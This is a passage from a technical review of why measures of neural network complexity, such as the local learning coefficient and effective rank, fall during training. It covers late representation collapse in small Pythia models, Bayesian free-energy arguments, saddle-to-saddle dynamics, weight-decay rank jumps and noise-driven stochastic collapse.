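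Weaker directions can also remain useful when the effective rank is lower. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they held most of what the model needed to answer the science questions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, accuracy fell from 83.8 to 22.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing among four answers. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9 percent.

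Li and colleagues reproduced the expansion and contraction in a toy model with a linear layer followed by a linear classifier. The model first learned to separate the common classes, and its representations spread out as it became more confident about them. It then learned the rare classes. Because it had fewer dimensions than classes, it had to reuse existing directions, and the strongest direction grew fastest.

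The effective rank depends only on each direction's share of the total variance, so it can fall even when the variance grows in every direction and the representation loses nothing. For example, if the variances in two directions grow from 4 and 4 to 16 and 8, the effective rank falls from 2 to about 1.9.

In the toy model, the contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for every class. With squared error instead of the usual loss for classifiers, the effective rank only rose and then levelled off. This mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in the LLC estimate for the regression transformer, which was trained on squared error. Li and colleagues call their findings on the language models themselves primarily correlational.

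### Late collapse in small language models

In some of the smallest Pythia models, the representations collapsed late in training and performance got worse. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot found that the loss on ordinary training text rose late in training in models with up to 410 million parameters (*Why do small language models underperform?*, 2024). The table compares the best and final checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model.

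| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Choosing the right ending for a story | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Science questions | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Easy school science questions | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Godey and colleagues measured the anisotropy of the representations, which is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. It is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. In the final layer, anisotropy rose abruptly around the time performance began to decline. Only the models with 160 million parameters or fewer were strongly affected, so the rise in anisotropy does not perfectly match the rise in loss.

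The singular values of the unembedding weights measure how strongly the unembedding uses each direction. In the small models, they became more and more equal, until the largest suddenly grew far above the rest. By this measure, the unembedding first became more complex and then abruptly simpler. In the larger models, the singular values were more stable and showed no clear trend.

Godey and colleagues think the small models had too few dimensions. A table of next-token scores, with a row for every context and a column for every token, would need many independent patterns. The scores a model produces can have no more independent patterns than its final vector has coordinates. To test this, they froze several larger models and trained new unembeddings of limited rank on top of them. Performance worsened noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. They also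 built tables of next-token probabilities from sequences of five tokens. An approximation with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000.

This shows that a narrow final layer limits performance, but that limit was there from the beginning, so it doesn't explain why performance would get worse after having been better. The timing makes the collapse a plausible cause, though something else could have caused both the collapse and the drop in performance. Godey and colleagues suspect that the dominant direction after the collapse reflects how common each token is. If so, the function may have become simpler as well, by relying more on overall token frequency and less on context. They leave this for future work.

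The evidence comes from one family of models because no other suite had enough released checkpoints at these sizes. OPT-125M, a similarly sized model from another family, did not have strongly aligned vectors in its final layer, so the collapse is not inevitable in small models.

### Falling complexity and performance

A fall in complexity is a poor guide to whether a model is getting better or worse.

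| What became simpler | What the measure concerns | Performance meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information in image classifiers | Weights | Slightly better, but early blur was harder to undo |
| LLC estimate in the one-head list-sorter | Weights | Accuracy unchanged |
| Intrinsic dimension in BERT | Representations | Better |
| Binned information, 85% of inputs used for training | Representations | Mostly better |
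| Binned information, 5% of inputs used for training | Representations | Worse |
| Effective rank in larger language models | Representations | Better |
| Spread of directions in the smallest Pythia models | Representations | Worse |

The same fall in complexity can accompany better performance on one test and worse performance on another. After pretraining, developers often train a language model further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Li and colleagues found that this training steadily lowered the effective rank of a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the model on competition mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. After 2,400 steps, it solved more problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. It had become more reliable on some problems, but its attempts had become less varied.

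The measures can also move in opposite directions in the same family of models. In most Pythia models, the LLC estimate rose over the checkpoints that Urdshals and colleagues studied, whereas the effective rank that Li and colleagues measured fell for a long stretch of training. The two studies may not cover exactly the same steps, but both results could hold even if they do, because a model can concentrate the variance of its vectors in fewer directions while more of its weights need precise values.

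Two measures of the representations can also conflict. Effective rank describes how the vectors vary around their average, whereas cosine similarity also depends on the average itself. Adding the same large vector to every representation would make them all point in nearly the same direction, as they do in the smallest Pythia models, without changing the effective rank.

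## Why training would move toward simpler solutions

The regression transformer's gains collapsed while the loss was still falling, and without weight decay pushing them toward zero. An explanation of why training simplifies a network should fit both facts. Bayesian statistics gives a reason to expect simpler solutions, but it describes an ideal learner rather than gradient descent. The standard theory of how gradient descent learns predicts that complexity rises, though some newer work allows for it to fall.

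### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights. After n examples it has turned the prior into a posterior, in which weights that fit the examples badly have become less probable. One can divide the space of weights into regions and ask how much posterior probability each holds. The answer is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives

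F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c

Here L is the loss on the n examples at the region's best point, and λ is the LLC at that point. The remainder c changes little with n. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues include in c a penalty for regions with little prior probability.

The term λ·log n comes from the volume of weights whose loss is close to the minimum. After n examples, weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have almost no probability. The remaining weights fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when the multiplicity m is 1. The region's probability is therefore proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this expression is n·L + λ·log n.

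Suppose two regions have the same loss, but λ is 100 in one and 60 in the other. At n = 1,000,000, log n is 13.8, so their free energies differ by 40 × 13.8, or about 553 nats. If c is the same for both, the simpler region is e^553 times as probable. But a loss 0.00055 nats lower per example could offset this for the complex region, so with this much data, complexity matters only when the losses are almost equal.

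The remainder c can also matter, because regions in a high-dimensional space can differ enormously in volume. A region that is 1.3 percent narrower than another along each of the regression transformer's 51,717 weights has e^700 times less volume. If this difference raised the simpler region's c by 700, the complex region would stay more probable until 40·log n reached 700, at about 40 million examples. So a Bayesian learner could, in principle, move to a simpler region late in learning.

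The argument also requires the exact LLC to fall, which a partial collapse of the gains does not guarantee. Gradient training must also end up in each region with roughly the probability the posterior assigns to it. Hoogland and colleagues say that relating gradient training to Bayesian learning will take further theoretical progress.

### Why an ideal learner would skip the complex solution

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that a bias of this kind may drive the collapse, but they also raise an objection. If two solutions have the same loss, an ideal posterior would not have concentrated around the more complex one first. If the transformer reached the more complex solution and then left it, the cause must be some difference between Bayesian learning and gradient training.

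This objection is stronger for the regression run, because the losses were not equal. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the squared error fell by about 0.12. With a noise variance of 0.125, that amounts to 0.12/(2 × 0.125), or 0.48 nats per prediction. The model had seen about 10 million sequences by step 40,000. If each counts as one example, the lower loss amounts to about 4.9 million nats, while the fall of 56.4 in the LLC estimate, taken at face value, amounts to about 910 nats.

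A Bayesian learner with that much data would therefore already have been at the later solution, almost entirely because of its lower loss. The remainder c could hardly reverse this, since it would have to differ between the two solutions by about 95 nats per weight. The transformer was still at the earlier solution because gradient descent had not yet found the better one, so the explanation has to account for the path training takes.

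Bayesian transitions usually go the other way, toward lower loss and higher complexity. Chen, Lau and colleagues worked out a case in which both numbers are known exactly. Their network squeezes six inputs through two hidden numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one input is active at a time. Each of the six columns of W is an arrow in a plane. In one solution, the tips of five arrows form a regular pentagon and the sixth arrow has length zero, so its input has no effect on the network's output. In another, the tips of all six form a hexagon. The last two columns of the table give n·L + λ·log n.

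| Solution | λ | Loss | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 39.1 | 752 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 44.0 | 560 |

The hexagon has the higher λ because it needs precise values for three more weights, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias, each of which adds 1/2. The hexagon's lower loss doesn't make up for this added complexity with 100 examples, but easily does with 10,000.

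Chen, Lau and colleagues also trained such networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The loss fell in sudden steps, and the LLC estimate jumped up at each one. They propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each jump. This may well be right for the toy model, but it is harder to apply to the regression transformer. There, the later solution has both the lower loss and the lower LLC estimate, so there is no trade-off between loss and complexity for more data to change.

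### Why linear networks usually become more complex

In 2019, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published a theory that follows the path of gradient descent in detail for deep linear networks. Hoogland and colleagues cite it as an account in which a network learns progressively more complex approximations of its data, but point out that it does not cover stages in which the local learning coefficient (LLC) falls.

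A single path through a two-layer network shows where the steps come from. Let two weights multiply to give a strength s, let the correct strength be c, and let the loss be (s − c)²/2. If both weights start out equal, following the gradient gives

ds/dt = 2s(c − s)

When s is tiny, it grows slowly, so it stays near zero for a long time. It then grows quickly and levels off at c. Larger strengths grow sooner. A network with several independent paths therefore learns them one at a time, and the loss plateaus before each one. During a plateau, the network is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Researchers therefore call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

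Suppose a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs has to learn strengths of 4, 1 and 0.25, each starting from 0.0001. The last column of the table gives the lowest LLC of a network that has learned a correct map of that rank, calculated with the earlier formula for reduced-rank regression.

| Strength learned | Time to reach half its final value | Rank so far | Lowest LLC |
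|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 15.6 | 3 | 4.5 |

In this equation, a strength s that starts small only rises toward c, so the rank can only go up. This fits the regression transformer's early training, when its LLC estimate climbed steeply, but not its later training.

However, the prediction depends on s starting small. If a path begins with s = 1 and the correct strength is zero, the equation becomes ds/dt = −2s², and s shrinks to 0.0099 by time 50 and to 0.001 by time 500. The loss falls as s shrinks, because the path was adding error. So plain gradient descent can shrink a harmful connection toward zero without weight decay or noise. The shrinking keeps slowing and s never reaches zero, so the exact LLC would not change, though the estimate could.

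This may be the simplest explanation that fits both facts, but it assumes that the regression transformer still had connections that added error at step 40,000, which nobody has shown. The deletion test suggested in the comparison with cleanup would also check this assumption. If removing the coordinates whose gains later vanish lowered the loss on ordinary inputs, the loss alone would be enough to explain why those gains shrink.

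### Coefficients that switch off again

A linear network can sometimes drop something it has learned, even when its weights start out vanishingly small. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) studies networks that predict a number from several features, where each feature's coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The paper works out the whole path of gradient descent for infinitely small steps and a starting scale α that goes to zero. In this limit, the coefficients stay constant between jumps to new values.

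Each coefficient starts near zero and grows exponentially, so it stays negligible until the accumulated pull on it reaches a fixed threshold. If we scale the threshold to 1, the accumulated pull stays between −1 and +1. The coefficient can be positive only while the accumulated pull is at +1 and negative only while it is at −1, and it must be zero in between.

One of their examples has two features. Over the data, the first has a squared length of 1 and the second 0.1, and their inner product is 0.2. The correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. The network makes these stops:

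| Coefficients | Squared error | Relative time spent there |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.28 | 3 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.24 | 1 |
| (0, 1.6) | 0.024 | 10 |
| (−0.2, 2) | 0 | Stays |

The first feature resembles the second and is much larger, so the network begins by using it in place of the second, with a positive coefficient. Once the second feature becomes active, using the first this way increases the error, and its coefficient drops to zero. The first feature's correct coefficient is negative, but its total must fall from +1 to −1 before the coefficient can become nonzero again, which takes most of the run.

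Pesme and Flammarion prove that the loss falls at every jump in this setting. Their analysis has no noise and no weight decay. This mechanism therefore fits the two facts from the regression run well. It also makes precise the idea that a network may learn a crude method early in training and later discard it.

It explains a fall in complexity less well. In this example the number of active coefficients goes 0, 1, 1, 2 and never drops. It can drop on other data, since several coefficients may switch on or off at the same jump. But Pesme and Flammarion prove that when the features are nearly uncorrelated and the correct coefficients differ clearly in size, coefficients switch on one at a time and never switch off. The inputs to the regression transformer were uncorrelated, though the features it built from them internally may not have been.

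Setting a coefficient to zero does not necessarily lower the exact LLC either. When the data determine every coefficient, as they do here, each product uᵢvᵢ contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, like the products vᵢgᵢ in the transformer's final layer. In both cases, only the sampled estimate could fall. For the exact LLC to fall, setting a coefficient to zero would have to leave other weights free to vary, as happens when a channel with many incoming weights dies.

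Pesme and Flammarion mention an extension to a wider class of networks, under stronger assumptions about the path, in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, a 2023 paper by Boix-Adsera and colleagues. That title describes rising complexity, which is the usual direction.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

With weight decay, simplification can become irreversible. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) studied linear networks with at least three layers, trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. They proved that SGD always has some chance of moving from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one, and no chance of moving back.

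A path cannot recover once its weights are small enough. Consider a path of three equal weights w, whose strength is w³. The pull from the data on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, w², while weight decay shrinks the weight in proportion to w, so the decay is stronger when w is small. For example, if the pull from the data is at most w² and the decay is 0.2w, any weight below 0.2 shrinks to zero. In a two-layer network, both forces are proportional to w, so a small weight can recover if the pull from the data has the larger coefficient.

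SGD enters this trap only after an unlucky run of examples. It trains on one randomly chosen entry of the matrix at a time. Occasionally it draws from the same few columns for many steps in a row, while the weights for the other columns decay. If those weights get small enough, they cannot recover when their columns are drawn again.

In one of Wang and Jacot's experiments, the network was trained on three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, two 1s on the diagonal and 0.25 off it. Setting the missing entry to 4 gives the matrix rank 1. Ordinary gradient descent usually produced a small number instead, which gives rank 2. In a three-layer network trained by SGD with strong decay and a high learning rate, the rank dropped to 1 at around step 2,000. Copies branched off before the drop and trained more gently got the missing entry wrong, while copies from after the drop got it right.

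Weight decay makes the jump permanent, but it does not necessarily favor the simpler solution. To fit the three known entries exactly in a three-layer network, the rank-1 matrix needs a total squared weight of about 7.9, while the best nearby rank-2 matrix needs only about 5.9. Wang and Jacot stress that rank is what matters here, unlike in the Bayesian picture, where a solution's loss helps determine how often training visits it.

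Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the wait for a jump can be absurdly long. For a matrix with d columns, their proof guarantees only that the chance of reaching rank r within T steps is at least (r/d)^T. With a decay strength of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, T is on the order of 50, so the guaranteed chance for the 2 × 2 matrix is about 10⁻¹⁵. The real network jumped far sooner than this bound suggests. But when they lowered the corner entry to 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did.

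This mechanism can't have caused the collapse in the regression transformer. In the proof, only weight decay pushes small weights to zero, and that run had none. The theory is also hard to reconcile with a loss that keeps falling. If training continues long enough at a fixed weight decay and learning rate, SGD ends up at rank 1 even when the data require a higher rank, so the fit eventually gets worse.

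The two-layer language model did have weight decay, which makes it a more natural candidate, but the decay was too slow to account by itself for anything that vanished from the model during stage LM3. Hoogland and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05, so the decay multiplies each weight by 0.99995 at every AdamW step. Over the 2,000 steps of LM3, a weight that no longer helped reduce the loss would have shrunk by only about 10 percent.

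### How gradient noise can shrink weights

Noise in the gradients can have much the same effect as weight decay. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that SGD cannot leave certain sets of weights. For example, if a hidden neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, their gradients are zero on every batch, so the neuron stays dead. This holds for any activation function that is zero at zero, such as ReLU or tanh. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights also get identical gradients, so they stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

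Noise can pull weights toward such a set because the noise weakens near the set. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. One step up and one step down multiply the weight by 0.75, so ten of each leave it at about 6 percent of its original size. In a typical run the weight therefore shrinks toward zero, although its average over all possible runs stays at the starting value because it grows very large in a few of them.

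Training adds a pull from the loss. If the loss pushes a small weight away from zero at rate μ, and noise of strength ζ multiplies it at random, its typical size changes like

e^((μ − ζ²/2)·t)

Chen, Kunin and colleagues illustrate how noise can drive a weight w to zero with the loss (w² − μ)²/4, which has two minima at ±√μ and a peak at zero. The weight collapses to zero if ζ²/2 is greater than μ, where ζ is the strength of the noise. With μ = 1.5, weak noise leaves the weight near ±1.22, where the loss is zero. Once ζ exceeds about 1.73, the weight ends up at zero, where the loss is 0.5625. Noise can therefore make a network simpler even when this raises its training loss.

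They extended the analysis to two-layer linear networks with noise in the training answers, under some strong assumptions about the starting weights and the form of the noise. The strengths follow the same equation as before with a noise term added, and a small strength typically changes like

e^((2c − ηζ²)·t)

where η is the learning rate. Take the network with strengths 4, 1 and 0.25 again and let ηζ² be 1. The strengths of 4 and 1 survive. The strength of 0.25 now shrinks like e^(−t/2), and by time 20 it is about 22,000 times smaller. So noise can remove a path that training without noise would have learned, and does so faster than the loss removes a harmful one in the same equation.

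Chen, Kunin and colleagues conjecture a formula for the average strength over time. By that formula, the noise would act just like weight decay with a coefficient of ηζ²/2, even in a network trained without weight decay. This might help explain why networks sometimes grok without it.

Lowering the learning rate weakens the effect. If η drops to a tenth in the example, ηζ² is 0.1 and the strength of 0.25 can grow again, but it has to regain everything it lost. The longer the high rate lasted, the longer the recovery takes. The weak paths in this setting mostly carry noise from the training data, so the delay keeps the network from overfitting.

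Chen, Kunin and colleagues found signs that training moves toward simpler solutions in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They trained both at a learning rate of 0.1, long past the point where training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, and then lowered the rate to 0.01. Networks that spent longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons, because many neurons had become near copies of one another. These networks also did better on test images after the rate was lowered.

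The theory does not need weight decay, but these experiments used it, with a strength of 0.0005. Long training at a high learning rate was associated with simpler networks, but because of the weight decay, the experiments can't show how much of the simplification came from noise alone.

### Whether noise could have collapsed the gains

Chen, Kunin and colleagues leave transformers out for simplicity, though they expect much of the theory to apply. The final layer of the regression transformer does have a suitable set of weights. Coordinate i affects the prediction through

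vᵢ · (gᵢ·xᵢ + bᵢ)

where xᵢ is the normalized input, gᵢ is the gain, bᵢ is the bias, and vᵢ is the unembedding weight. If vᵢ, gᵢ and bᵢ are all zero, all three gradients are zero on every batch, and plain SGD would never revive the coordinate. In the actual run, many coordinates came close to this state.

The gradients also kept varying from batch to batch, however well the model predicted, because each answer contained fresh random noise. The theory assumes similarly noisy answers. But gradient noise can nearly vanish in a classifier that has fitted its training set perfectly.

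The timing also roughly fits. The learning rate was still rising during most of the fall in the LLC estimate, which would have made increasingly strong paths vulnerable to collapse. But the rate was already rising before step 40,000, so the noise during that period would have to have been too weak to stop the model from learning what it needed.

Noise can remove useful paths, which would raise the loss. Since the loss fell, noise could have caused the collapse in complexity only if it removed mainly paths that did not help, or if the model improved enough elsewhere to outweigh the damage.

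The larger difficulty is that the proof concerns SGD, but the regression run used Adam. With SGD, a weight ten times closer to zero gets gradients about ten times smaller, so its random steps shrink in proportion. Adam largely cancels this effect because it divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A weight near zero therefore keeps taking random steps of about the same length, which removes the multiplicative effect that drives typical weights to zero under SGD. A weight at exactly zero would still stay there, but it is unclear whether anything would move it to zero in the first place.

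Retraining the regression model with plain SGD would restore the conditions of the proof, and the way the weights shrink would then help identify the cause. Noise should make the products vᵢgᵢ fall exponentially, while a product that shrinks only because it adds error should fall more slowly, roughly as 1/t.

Increasing the batch size would test whether noise drives the collapse in the original set-up. One could restart from the checkpoint at step 40,000 with the same learning rate schedule but batches of 4,096 sequences instead of 256, which would cut the variance of the gradient noise by a factor of sixteen. The gains should then shrink much less if noise drives the collapse. If they shrink because the loss is lower without them, the larger batches should make little difference.

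In the image classifiers, changing the batch size had complicated effects that the theory did not predict. Chen, Kunin and colleagues suspect this is because training went through a fixed set of images in shuffled order and altered them at random. Neither applies to the regression task, where every sequence is new, so changing the batch size there should be a cleaner test of the theory.
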